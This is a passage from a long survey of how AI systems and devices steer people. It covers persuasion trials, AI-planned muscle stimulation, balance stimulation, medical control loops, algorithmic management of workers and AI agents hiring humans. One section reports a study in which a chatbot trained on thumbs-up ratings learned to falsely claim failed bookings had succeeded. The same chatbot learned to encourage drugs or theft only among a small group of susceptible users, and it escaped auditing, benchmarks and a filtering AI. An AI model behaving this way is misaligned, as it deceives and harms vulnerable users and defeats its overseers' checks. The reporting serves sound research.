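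Rival messages also limit persuasion. If one campaign's chatbot argues for a tax and another's argues against it, much of their influence may cancel out. But Hackenburg and colleagues observe that both campaigns might depend on the same few AI suppliers, which could decide what positions their models would argue for. And a worn assistant might deliver one side's message just as the wearer is choosing, when no rival message is present.

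### Actions, and what remained months later

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants, in which chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. Conversations with an AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. The experiments showed no sign that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour went together. An AI that is good at changing opinions will therefore not necessarily be good at changing conduct, and measuring one effect is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

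One of the trials against human experts measured donations to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and talked with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then donate any part of the bonus to that charity. People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

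These are real actions, but easy ones. Signing a petition takes seconds, and participants had received the pound only minutes earlier. Getting people to walk for ten minutes every evening is harder, as the HeartSteps trials found. A one-off purchase is probably more like the donation than the daily walk, though giving away a windfall may be easier than spending one's own money.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation trial, the researchers gave participants in it another pound. Those who had talked to the AI no longer donated detectably more.

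So most of the influence wore off. This is a serious weakness for someone who wants lasting control over a person's opinions, but a charity keeps the money it received, and a vote stands even if the voter's enthusiasm later fades. An operator could also try again. If every conversation left a lasting shift of 1.9 points and these shifts added up, ten conversations would move a person 19 points. If the later conversations only repeated what she had already heard, the total might stay near 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effects add up. In the example of the dental appointment, the success rate was 88 per cent or 19 per cent depending on the answer to the same question.

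### Learning from a thumbs-up

The AI persuaders in these trials followed a strategy that researchers had written into their instructions. A system that learns from its users' reactions might find other strategies, including ones that nobody wanted.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot learns from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies have good reasons to train on these ratings, which are free and reflect what customers like. The researchers started with a language model that its makers had already trained to behave safely. They let it talk to simulated users who rated its responses, trained it to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up, and repeated the cycle.

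Within a few rounds, the model had learned to do things its safety training discouraged. It encouraged simulated users who said they had an urge to take drugs or steal, because they rated it higher when it did. In another setting, the model had to book a ticket with software that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

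The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the simulated users susceptible, while the rest rewarded honest advice. The model learned to use background information to tell the two groups apart, and gave harmful advice only to the susceptible users. It did so even when the background information did not openly describe them as gullible. This is a form of personalisation, since the model scores highest when it gives each group what that group rewards.

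Such behaviour is easy to miss when only 2 per cent of users are susceptible, though on a service with a hundred million users that is two million people. If an auditor reads 50 conversations chosen at random, the chance that none of them involves a susceptible user is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed it at that level, with the model scoring the same as before the training.

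Attempts to correct the problem worked only in part. Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to three-quarters of it in some runs, but this did little to reduce the harm and made the model look better on the tests. They also had another AI remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, and the filtering AI often let those conversations through.

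It is unclear whether anyone manipulated these users in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense. Nobody had told the model to hide anything or to seek out vulnerable users. Its written reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though such reasoning does not reliably show how a model reached its answer.

The study's obvious weakness is that its users were other language models, some of them instructed in ways that made them reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues also concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real people probably do reward flattery or false reassurance, and that this is enough. That is plausible, but the simulation cannot show how large the minority is or how reliably a model could recognise its members. When the researchers tried longer conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable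 and did not produce noticeably more harm.

There is less evidence from people, and it comes from different settings. Williams and colleagues cite a parallel study by Wen and others, in which models trained on human ratings became better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right. The attack in *Learning to Lie* worked on real teams in 2025, but the researchers had given the assistant a harmful objective, whereas Williams's model became harmful through training to win approval. By 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had thousands of transcripts, each with a record of how much the conversation changed the other person's view. They have published only 24 examples, partly because the annotated transcripts could be used to train persuasive models.

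### From the chat window to the ear

None of these experiments put a persuasive agent into a worn device that read its wearer's live reactions. Dezfouli's adversary and Hackenburg's AI came closest. The adversary tracked its players from moment to moment, but it could offer them only smiley faces, shapes and small payments. Hackenburg's AI could argue about anything, but the only reactions it received were typed replies, and it did not learn from one participant to the next.

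A device with both abilities could at first be less powerful than either system if it has to speak, because the AI's main advantage in text was volume. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, one of the AI's 294-word replies would take two minutes to say aloud. The usual six replies in a conversation would take nearly twelve minutes, and most wearers would interrupt. Human persuaders would gain from speech, since the debaters wrote only about 34 words a minute. Most AI glasses have no display, so they would have to speak and would lose most of their speed advantage over a human persuader. A phone can show text, so it does not have this limitation.

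Live reactions might make up for the lost volume. The adversary in the game of squares did much better when its training matched the people it faced, and a worn device could collect months of data on one person. But the device would need feedback that is both frequent and informative, which the adversary got from every click. A wearer's expressions are ambiguous, and she can respond to suggestions only as often as she tolerates getting them.

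The effect of familiarity is harder to assess because all the persuaders in Hackenburg's trials were strangers to the people they talked to. The researchers warn that AI might not outdo a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts. An assistant that had spent a year reminding its wearer of names and appointments would no longer be a stranger. It might then persuade with far fewer than 37 claims, or the wearer might have learned when to ignore it.

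## Can devices move the body or change its state directly?

Some devices act on the body directly, rather than persuading the wearer to act, by contracting a muscle, disturbing the sense of balance, releasing a hormone or stimulating part of the brain. Mueller and colleagues place such devices on a range, from prompts that leave the movement to the user to devices that cause a movement the user may find impossible to resist while it is happening. Their examples include motorised leg frames that help patients walk after surgery and adjust how much help they give.

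A device that moves the body with electric current doesn't have to persuade the person, so the doubts about persuasion matter less here. Other limits apply, such as how strong and precise the movement is and whether they will wear the electrodes.

### How a current moves a limb

Electrical muscle stimulation sends short pulses of current through pads stuck to the skin above a muscle. The pulses make the nerves in the muscle fire, so the muscle contracts and the joint moves. Pads at different places on the forearm can curl the fingers, straighten them or turn the wrist. Physiotherapists have used the technique for a long time, and computer scientists have written roughly 150 papers on interactive versions.

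An electrically stimulated muscle contraction differs from a voluntary one. *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the nervous system normally starts with small nerve cells, whose muscle fibres are weak but slow to tire, and adds stronger fibres as the task demands. That order lets people control force finely. A current through the skin recruits weak and strong fibres together, so the contraction is fast and abrupt. It also uses the stronger fibres, which tire easily, from the start, so a stimulated muscle tends to tire sooner than one doing the same work voluntarily.

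Electrical muscle stimulation is also imprecise. Guruvugari, Nith and Lopes (2026), in *Modeling Perceived Force of Electrical Muscle Stimulation to Improve User's Recall*, report that PossessedHand, an early system, could move only five of the hand's 16 joints independently, while the other 11 moved with their neighbours. Later systems are more precise, partly because they put electrodes on the back of the hand, but they still can't reach many deeper muscles. Because bodies differ, someone usually has to position the electrodes and set the current for each user.

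Feedback helps with force. In Guruvugari and colleagues' experiment, 12 people gripped a handle containing a force sensor while a controller adjusted the length of the pulses. The thermostat described earlier used only the sign of the error *e*. This controller used a more refined rule,

*u* = *Pe* + *I*∫*e* d*t* + *D* d*e*/d*t*,

where *u* is the command and *P*, *I* and *D* are fixed weights. The three terms respond to the present gap between target and measured force, the gap accumulated so far, and the speed at which the gap is changing. The strongest grip that participants found comfortable averaged about 4.3 kilograms, when many adults can squeeze with 30 or more.

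Participants then tried to reproduce each force on their own, and overshot by a median of 19 per cent. The median overshoot was 80 per cent at the lightest force, 500 grams, and 4 per cent at the strongest. The error came from how people felt or remembered the force, not from the controller. A correction fitted to the individual predicted recall better than one fitted to everyone in 10 of the 12 cases, so even a device that only demonstrates a movement has to be calibrated to each user.

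### From a spoken request to an electrode

Older muscle-stimulation systems played back movements that a programmer had written in advance. One could make the user's hand shake a can of spray paint before use, but it would have done the same with a can of cooking oil, which doesn't need shaking. *Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out the movement from the situation. The paper won a Best Paper Award at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, according to the University of Chicago's *When AI Meets Muscle*.

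The user wears camera glasses and a posture-tracking suit with 80 stimulation channels. In the main example, she is in Germany and can't work out how to open a window that tilts inwards from the top.

1. **Request.** She says, "EMS, help me open this window for ventilation". The system takes a picture from the glasses and adds her location.
2. **Explanation.** OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model writes a short tutorial for the task. Separate programs identify which hand is holding what, since a language model tends to assume that people are right-handed.
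3. **Movements.** The model turns the tutorial into a sequence of movements, using a description of her current pose such as "palm up".
4. **Muscles.** For each movement, the model picks from a list of actions that the electrodes can produce.
5. **Limits.** A program with fixed rules checks every action against the range of the joint and its present angle. If the wrist should turn 45 degrees but has only 14 left, the program assigns the other 31 to the elbow.
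6. **Consent.** The system reads out which parts of the body it will move and waits for her to say "EMS, continue".
7. **Stimulation and checking.** The suit delivers the current and tracks the joint. If the joint stays still for three seconds, stimulation stops. If it moves the opposite way, the system takes this as a refusal and ends the session. Afterwards, it takes another picture and chooses the next step.

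The last item lets the system use the result of one movement to choose the next. When it helped a user open a pill bottle, for example, it detected that the cap was still on and repeated the twisting movement. That failed too, because the cap had to be pushed before it was turned. The user asked for something different, and the system's second plan produced the right movement.

It took 23.6 seconds on average to generate a plan. That is tolerable for a stubborn window, but useless for catching a falling glass.

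### What each part contributed

To find out which parts mattered, Ho and colleagues removed them one at a time (an ablation study) and had each version plan 12 tasks. Three of the researchers, serving as the experts, had written their own instructions for the same tasks. A program then gave each generated plan penalty points for the changes needed to turn it into the expert version: 1 for an unnecessary instruction, 6 for a missing one, and 2 for moving the wrong joint or the wrong side of the body.

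| Version | Average cost | Average with all corrections counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 15.4 | 10 |
| Without the user's pose | 24.6 | 11 |
| Without picture, location or specific request | 28.4 | 12 |
| Without joint limits and related knowledge | 30.8 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 with only a list of valid movements | 45.6 | 19 |

Each part prevented a different error. Without the picture, the system told the user of a disposable camera to press the shutter but didn't tell them to wind on the film. Without the pose, it treated both of a golfer's hands as already on the club and did nothing. Without joint limits, it tried to turn a wrist 180 degrees.

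The size of the full system's advantage depends partly on how errors are weighted. It made about a third as many errors as the bare model by the weighted count, but about half as many by the plain count, which hardly changed when a single part was removed. It never matched the experts' instructions perfectly, but some of the differences may be harmless, since people can open a bottle in more than one way.

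### When the device was wrong on purpose

In the user study, 12 people tried six tasks with electrodes on their arms, hands, shoulder and neck. Ho and colleagues had generated the instructions beforehand, and an experimenter triggered them when a participant gave a spoken command, so the study did not test the live system. Participants heard no description of the coming movement and had to interpret what their muscles did.

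The instructions for the tilting window were correct, and all 12 people opened it. The researchers deliberately put errors in the instructions for the other five tasks. The stimulation shook the left hand when the spray can was in the right, turned the neck instead of the hand, or made people pull the release lever of a magnetic sweeper before the magnet had picked up any nails.

Participants still succeeded in 90 per cent of these trials. In roughly two-thirds of them, they noticed that something was wrong and told the system to think again, after which it gave the correct instructions. In 28 per cent, they managed with the faulty instructions alone. One participant felt their left hand shaking and shook the can with their right. Five people painted successfully without realising that they should have shaken the can, and the researchers counted these as failures.

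Nobody tried the tasks without stimulation, so the success rates do not show how much the current helped, and most adults can eventually work out how to open a pill bottle on their own. The study does show that the device worked more by teaching participants a gesture than by moving their bodies for them. The current was often too weak to open the bottle and did not show them where to aim the sweeper, so participants copied the gesture and supplied the strength and aim themselves.

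Participants could catch the system's errors because they knew the goal of the task. Someone who wants paint on the paper can see that shaking the wrong hand isn't helping. This safeguard would be weaker if the wearer didn't know the device's objective or trusted the device too readily. A few participants saw a purpose in movements that had none. When the current bent one participant's elbow for no reason in the camera task, the participant concluded that the system was suggesting a look through the viewfinder.

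### A hand on a commercial model

The suit and medical stimulator in that project are laboratory equipment, but a cruder version needs much less. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built one, Human Operator, in a 48-hour competition in 2026, according to Min's *What if AI could move your hand?* (2026). The user speaks a request, and a head-mounted camera captures the scene. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Human Operator*, the system sends both to Anthropic's commercial Claude service, which generates commands for the fingers and wrist. A small circuit board then operates relays, or electrical switches, that send current to the pads.

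The students demonstrated a wave, a few piano notes and an "OK" sign. Human Operator's *We gave AI a body* promises "mastery without the years" but reports no measurements or user study, so the prototype is poor evidence that AI can teach people the piano. The description also doesn't mention a check on joint limits or a spoken preview, both of which the Chicago system has. The prototype is better evidence that such a system takes little money or skill to build, because a small team connected a general-purpose model to a human hand in a weekend without training its own model.

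In both projects, the user starts the exchange and names the task, and the language model chooses the movements. Someone could change the program to skip the request and the confirmation without changing the electrodes. The wearer would still feel the tingling and could pull the electrodes off.

### Tilting the sense of balance

Galvanic vestibular stimulation acts on a person's balance by passing a current, usually of a milliamp or two, between pads on the bone behind each ear. The balance nerves carry signals from the inner ears about how the head tilts and turns. The current increases the nerve's firing on the side of the negative electrode and reduces it on the other, much as a tilt towards the negative side would. The body corrects for this false tilt by swaying towards the positive electrode, and a person who is walking veers that way.

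Reversing the current reverses the sway, so an operator who could track a walker's position could nudge her left or right as needed. That is closer to Dennett's definition of control than using an electrode that can only bend a finger. Mueller and colleagues include the technique among the ways computers already act on bodies, some of which are used in games where players willingly give up their balance.

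However, the body uses the eyes, the joints and the soles of the feet, as well as the inner ear, to sense whether the head is upright, and people sway less with their eyes open than closed. A walker who sees that she is drifting towards a kerb can correct her course. The current also cannot make her start walking, and an operator cannot simply increase it until she complies, because stronger currents cause discomfort and dizziness.

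### Fast movements and the sense of agency

Participants in the window and pill-bottle study had time to think and resist. Shorter movements leave less time, and may also affect the *sense of agency*, the feeling of causing one's own actions.

Engineers had already used stimulation to speed up reactions by moving the muscle before the user could. When the stimulation came just before the user would have moved, people kept more of the feeling that they had acted. But the device had to predict whether the user would want to move.

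Tanaka and colleagues avoided the guess by using a signal from the muscle itself as the trigger. Electrodes on the forearm pick up the electrical activity that comes just before a voluntary contraction, and the device stimulates the same muscle about 0.3 milliseconds later. This speeds up a movement that has already begun, because the current recruits the fast fibres immediately. A stimulated contraction takes around 10 milliseconds to produce force, while a voluntary one takes around 23 to turn the nerve signal into force.

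Twelve people tapped a sensor as soon as a green light came on. They took 198.6 milliseconds on average without the device's help and 175.3 with it, a gain of about 23 milliseconds. In a second task, they had to decide whether to tap, for a green light, or hold still, for a red one. The device was about 16 milliseconds faster in this task than the participants had been in practice trials, though some of that gain may have come from the practice.

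The researchers compared the new method with the older one, which stimulated the muscle at a preset time regardless of the light. After each trial, participants rated how much in control they felt, from 1 to 7.

| | Device triggered by the muscle | Device with preset timing |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control, green light | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Sense of control, red light | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Correct responses | 89.2% | 50.4% |

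With preset timing, the device fired on every red light, and participants could rarely stop their fingers from tapping. If they got all the green trials right, a score of 50.4 per cent means they held still on fewer than one red light in a hundred. One said it was "completely involuntary". Another stopped paying attention, and a third participant relaxed the hand because the tap would happen anyway.

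This is far more reliable than any prompt or post discussed so far, though it covers only a tap of two fingers. The slower system depended on cooperation, but this one didn't, because the movement ended before anyone could oppose it and the sensor took no more force to press than a key. By Dennett's definition, though, the device controlled only half of the choice, because it could make a participant tap but, with electrodes on that muscle alone, could not stop someone who wanted to tap.

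The muscle-triggered version usually left the decision to the user. Most of its errors were false alarms, in which it fired when the person had not meant to move. It also depends on a sensor that detects a decision from muscle signals shortly before the finger moves. For a few hundredths of a second, these signals show what the wearer is already starting to do, whereas glasses that track his gaze have to infer what he wants.

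Ratings of agency are a poor way to detect outside control. Six people said the preset stimulation left them unsure whether they or the device had started the movement, and seven described the muscle-triggered version as a kind of collaboration. A well-timed device could move someone who would then claim the action as her own, and a person may feel little agency over a movement she asked for.

### Medical loops that act without asking

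Some patients already use devices that adjust the state of their bodies throughout the day without their approving each change. The most common is automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin and blood sugar can rise dangerously. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. A program predicts the glucose level and controls how much insulin a pump on the body releases. In most systems, the user still has to enter meals, because injected insulin works too slowly to catch up once food starts raising blood sugar.

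Conditions for control are unusually good here, since the sensor follows a single number and the patient wants the system to succeed. Even so, meals, exercise and illness keep disturbing the level, and the program has to go on correcting it. An insulin pump can also act in only one direction. It lowers glucose, and when the level falls too far it can do no more than stop, leaving the patient to eat something sweet. (An intruder who took over the pump would have no use for that restraint.)

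Adaptive deep brain stimulation is more invasive. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain of a person with Parkinson's disease, and a conventional stimulator sends steady pulses that ease stiffness and tremor. An adaptive stimulator also records brain activity that tracks the symptoms and adjusts the current to match.

Not all patients describe such devices as a loss of control. People with automated insulin delivery often report better sleep and fewer worries because they no longer have to calculate doses all day, although some resent the alarms or find the system hard to trust.

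A patient with diabetes who lets a device control insulin gives up many small decisions and gains time for larger ones, much as with the pacemaker. Deep brain stimulation can affect mood as well as movement. A loop that regulated mood would be harder to judge, because it could alter the state of mind in which the patient decides whether to keep it.

### Steering a worm with light

In a 2024 experiment, a learning system discovered by trial and error how to make the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* go somewhere, which none of these medical loops has to do. *Discovering neural policies to drive behaviour by integrating deep reinforcement learning agents*, by Li, Kreiman and Ramanathan, describes the experiment.

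The worms were about a millimetre long and carried added genes that made selected nerve cells respond to light. Depending on the gene, a coloured lamp either activated or silenced those cells. This technique is called optogenetics. Each worm crawled in an arena four centimetres across, under a camera that took three pictures a second. From each picture, the program extracted six numbers describing the worm's position relative to a target and the angles of its head and body. It used the 90 numbers from the last 15 pictures to decide whether the lamp should be on or off. It scored higher when the worm got closer to the target.

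Training a program from scratch on live worms would have taken far too long, and no adequate simulation of the animal exists. Li and colleagues therefore recorded five hours of worms under a lamp that flashed at random, then shifted and rotated the recorded tracks to create more data. They trained 20 separate programs on the result and averaged their decisions, because single programs were unstable.

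The researchers could choose the target and use the light to steer worms towards it. In the first type of worm, the closest approach averaged 2.8 millimetres, which matched a steering rule that human experts had worked out earlier. Worms that got no light, or only random flashes, stayed significantly further away. The same training method succeeded in five of six genetically different types, including one in which the light silenced every nerve cell. For several of these, nobody had previously known a steering rule.

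So the program didn't need a theory of the worm, which supports Chollet's point that a learning system can keep whatever raises its score. But a program trained on the first type of worm tended to drive the second type away from the target, because the light acted on different cells. In the sixth type, where the light excited nerve cells that drive the muscles, the program found no rule that worked.

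The worms also continued to steer themselves. When the researchers put the target half a centimetre from a patch of food, eight out of ten worms of each of the two best-controlled types left the target and reached the food, although the program was still set to keep them at the target. When the target was on the food and paper obstacles were scattered across the plate, 11 of 20 worms of the first type reached it, compared with none of 20 without the program. Li and colleagues call this cooperation between two networks, and deny that the program was operating a soft robot. Their experiments with food support that view, but they did not test whether the program could steer a worm into something it would normally avoid.

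Little of the method transfers to people. The light reached the right cells only because the researchers had altered the worms' genes and the worms are transparent. A typical adult worm has 302 nerve cells and a human brain has about 86 billion, so five hours of recordings would cover a tiny share of what a person can do. The program had one task, in a bare dish, with a score that a camera could measure exactly. The worms could not find out what the lamp was for, and the longest trials lasted 20 minutes.

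## Where do machines already direct what people do?

A machine can get a person to walk to a chosen spot without lamps or electrodes if walking there is the person's job. When a warehouse scanner displays the number of a shelf at the far end of the building, the worker goes there almost every time, because her employer pays her to follow the scanner and may dismiss her if she doesn't. By comparison, a walking suggestion from the HeartSteps app added about 35 steps to the next half-hour, and the effect faded within weeks.

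The scanner is part of *algorithmic management*, software that assigns, times, monitors and scores people's work. Its sensors are scanners, phones, cameras and headsets, and its actuators are the screens and earpieces that deliver the next instruction. Pay, ratings and the threat of dismissal give the worker a reason to comply even when she finds the instruction pointless. Health apps and news feeds can't give their users such a reason.

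### The warehouse and the car

In a large warehouse for online orders, a scanner shows a worker where the next item is. She walks there, takes the item and scans its barcode. The scan confirms that she has the right item and records the time, so the software can calculate her rate and detect long gaps between scans. The software then chooses her next item, usually one that keeps the route short.

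A worker with a target of 100 items an hour has to average one every 36 seconds. If she spends five minutes in the toilet, she has to average one every 33 seconds for the rest of that hour to reach the target. A target can also depend on what other workers do. If managers warn the slowest 5 per cent of 200 workers each week, ten people get a warning however fast everyone works. When workers speed up to avoid a warning, the rate needed to avoid one rises too.

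Employers have ordinary reasons to use these systems. A shorter route saves the worker some walking, and a scan catches a wrong item before it reaches a customer. But a higher work rate does not show what caused the increase. A warehouse might double its output by halving the distance people walk or by making them hurry, and only injuries and exhaustion would reveal the difference. The average rate also rises if slow workers quit or lose their jobs, even if nobody who stays works any faster. To tell whether workers are conforming or being culled, researchers have to follow the same workers over time and count those who leave.

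A ride-hailing app has less power over each worker. It tracks the driver's location, offers her a trip and gives her a few seconds to accept. Passengers rate her, and the company can close her account. But she decides when to log on, so the company cannot order her to the airport. It can pay a bonus for going there. If 1,000 drivers are within reach and the bonus doubles each one's chance of going, from 5 to 10 per cent, about 50 extra cars arrive. This is population steering, because the company gets its cars without controlling any particular driver. Uber's message that a driver was $10 short of earning $330 works the same way, since the company needs only some of the drivers who see it to keep driving.

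Glasses and headsets can give workers instructions at shorter intervals. In October 2025, Amazon announced glasses for its delivery drivers that display walking directions and photograph the parcel at the door, so drivers don't have to take out a phone. A camera worn on the face could also record much more than a scanner, which registers only what the worker scans. A pause or a chat with a colleague appears in scanner data only as a gap, but a camera could show the reason for it. The footage could protect a worker who had stopped to help someone, but her employer could also use it to score more of what she does.

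### AI agents that hire people

In these examples, a company employs or contracts the worker and uses software to direct her. Since early 2026, programs have also been able to recruit people themselves. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating other software, can book a flight but needs a person to photograph a building. RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched that February, offers to supply people for such physical tasks.

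AI agents can hire people for tasks through the website RentAHuman. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 tasks publicly listed there on 20 February. A person can post a task by filling in a form on the website, a program can post one using an access key, and an agent can post one through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI programs to outside tools. The listing gives the price, the place and the number of people wanted. People apply, the requester assigns the work, and the platform holds the money until the worker is paid. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, RentAHuman says that it pays workers only once the agent is fully satisfied with the proof that the work is done, such as a photograph.

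An account named "Claude" offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the location embedded in the file. Another, "Clawdia", requested that someone hand a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time. A third system, GroundAssist, asked workers to telephone an organisation and send the answers to a web address where a program could collect them. Here a program issues the instruction and receives the result, and a human worker carries out the task.

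It is hard to tell how many of these requesters were machines. Of the 303 tasks, 99 came through an access key or the protocol. The share arriving through these two channels was highest at launch and then fell to about a quarter. A person can use either channel, and a program that operates a web browser would look like a person, so machines could have posted more or fewer than 99 tasks. Timing is better evidence. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, which is very fast for someone typing.

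RentAHuman attracted far more publicity than paid work. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports the platform's own count of more than 776,000 sign-ups. In Y Combinator's company profile, *RentAHuman*, Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. That is 4 cents per user per month, although this is the platform's income, not workers' earnings.

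The February listings offered 12,049 places for workers at a median of $25 each. Mehta and Deshkumar give inconsistent figures for the share of places filled, 0.8 per cent in one table and an implied 2.4 per cent or so in the text, but on either figure nearly all were empty. Of the 37 tasks marked "completed", 35 showed no place filled. One of the two researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. A reporter also earned nothing, as the title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent* (2026) indicates.

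By the end of May there were more listings but little more sign that machines were doing the hiring. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 genuine requests for work, though requesters had already cancelled 404 of them. The platforms labelled the requester as an agent or bot in only 72. Those labels are poor evidence, because in February RentAHuman had labelled 300 of 303 requesters as human, including every one that used an access key or the protocol. Of two rival sites, Human Pages had one listing and GoHireHumans had none. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

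### Proving that the work was done

A program that hires someone to photograph a bridge cannot check the bridge itself, so the worker has to supply the measurement as well as the work. YeckehZaare had two people classify what each listing asked for and a third settle their disagreements.

| What the listing asked for | Share of 779 listings |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
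| Photograph | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| Video | 26.6% |
| Use of an outside account, such as a social media profile | 24.4% |
| Work, availability or evidence on several occasions | 19.4% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |

The posted price in these advertisements leaves out part of what the worker is asked to give up. Someone who earns $10 for a photograph may also have revealed her name, her face and where she was that afternoon. The advertisements contain only requests, so they are not evidence of what workers actually handed over.

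Requests for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks appeared in 75.0 per cent of listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot, compared with 55.3 per cent of those labelled human. A program might need more evidence because it cannot visit the site, or agents might post different kinds of task. YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis because the agent listings came from only 20 displayed names and he chose the comparison after seeing the data.

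The computer scientist Umang Bhatt, in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, argues that this kind of work changes a person's role even when the task is harmless. A doctor who approves a treatment plan exercises authority, but one who only checks for a fever at a program's request is, in Bhatt's words, "functioning as a thermometer". The occupant of the heated house has likewise gone from choosing the temperature to reporting it. Bhatt calls such people "on call" rather than in the loop, because the program makes the decision and prompts them for facts it lacks.

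He also points out that an agent can use people nobody has hired. One user's agent reportedly telephoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients, and each employee who answered did a little unpaid work for it. Most of his other cases are hypothetical, such as an agent that calls its user's mother because she answers the phone faster than the user does. But the incentive behind them is plausible. If a program learns who replies quickly, it will send those people more questions, and they will lose time by being helpful.

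People on call to a program may also become less reliable sources of information. Bhatt gives the example of a content moderator who has too many flagged posts and starts approving them without reading them. The program then receives definite answers that carry little information. By Ashby's law, this weakens its control, because it can no longer distinguish between the situations it has to respond to. A well-designed system would therefore limit how many questions it asks in order to maintain its control, but only if it could detect that the answers had got worse.

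### The forecast of AI-directed labour

Some forecasters expect that AI directing human workers will become, for a time, the normal way of making things. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what would happen to physical production once AI could do most mental work. They expect robots to lag behind because building factories takes longer than copying programs. In the meantime, workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. The AI would follow what each worker did, give individual advice during the work, and adjust the plan for the whole project. This stage would need better AI but no new machinery, so it could come first and spread quickly, subject to regulation and people's willingness to adapt.

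Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold, by multiplying three guesses:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12 ≈ 10.

The first factor comes from studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker. The second comes from the gap between average and top firms. The third assumes that people whose office jobs have disappeared take up manual work, which increases the number of workers but not what each one produces. Without the third factor, the gain per worker is about sixfold.

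Multiplying the two remaining factors may count the effect of good workers twice, because good workers are part of why top firms are productive. Top firms also tend to have better equipment, which an earpiece can't provide. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by choosing a less extreme comparison group for firms than for workers, but the correction is rough. They call the whole piece a rough research note and add that higher productivity might come with a loss of freedom.

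The estimate could also be too low. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* relays David Manheim's objection that the assumed bell curve understates how much better the best workers are. If a few people are many times as productive as the average, bringing everyone up to their level would raise output by far more than estimated. But the AI can do this only if their advantage comes from knowledge it can pass on. It is easier to teach people to match a bricklayer who is fast because he plans the wall well than one who is fast because he is good with his hands.

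In the darker ending of AI 2027, a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a superintelligent system called Agent-5 directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, with few regulations and trillions of dollars of investment, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. Agent-5 gives them detailed instructions for building factories. By the end of that year, the zones produce a million robots a month and begin to need fewer human workers.

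In this story, wages are enough to persuade the workers. But the story depends on many other conditions, including an AI far more capable than any person, governments that follow its advice, and mass unemployment in office work. It also provides only weak independent support for Davidson and Hadshar, because its discussion of robot growth refers readers to Forethought, which published their note, and expresses basic agreement.

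How long people would remain in this role depends on the price and supply of robots. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces one worker at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks (30,000 / 30 = 1,000 hours, or about 42 days). At $5 an hour, it would take 6,000 hours, or more than eight months. Employers in rich countries would therefore have a strong reason to replace people with robots as soon as they could, but they could not all do so at once. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots have been produced so far, and expect it to take years to get from a perfect design to millions of copies.

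### Can instructions stand in for skill?

The forecast assumes that someone without training can do skilled work if a program tells them what to do next. Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, tested a modest version of this with 12 university students, who made tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet. They worked from a short description of the goal alone, with written instructions, or with an AI program in an augmented-reality headset.

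The program works from a map of the steps in each task. It uses the headset's camera to check which step the wearer has reached, and gives the next instruction by voice and on the display. If the wearer does something out of order or takes too long, it starts a conversation to identify the problem. Bellos and colleagues report that the program's guidance improved task completion.

That is limited support for the forecast. There were only 48 attempts with each kind of help, all by the same dozen students, and sessions lasted under five minutes on average. Each student did every task in all three ways, so practice may have affected the comparison. The researchers had also supplied the correct steps in advance. Agent-5 would have to work out the steps for factories nobody had ever built, and get thousands of people to carry them out in the right order for months.

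Doing skilled physical work is also a stricter test than answering questions about it. A beginner may know that she should keep a liquid sterile while transferring it and still contaminate it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that language models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, but that these results don't show whether the models help people at the bench. Most earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

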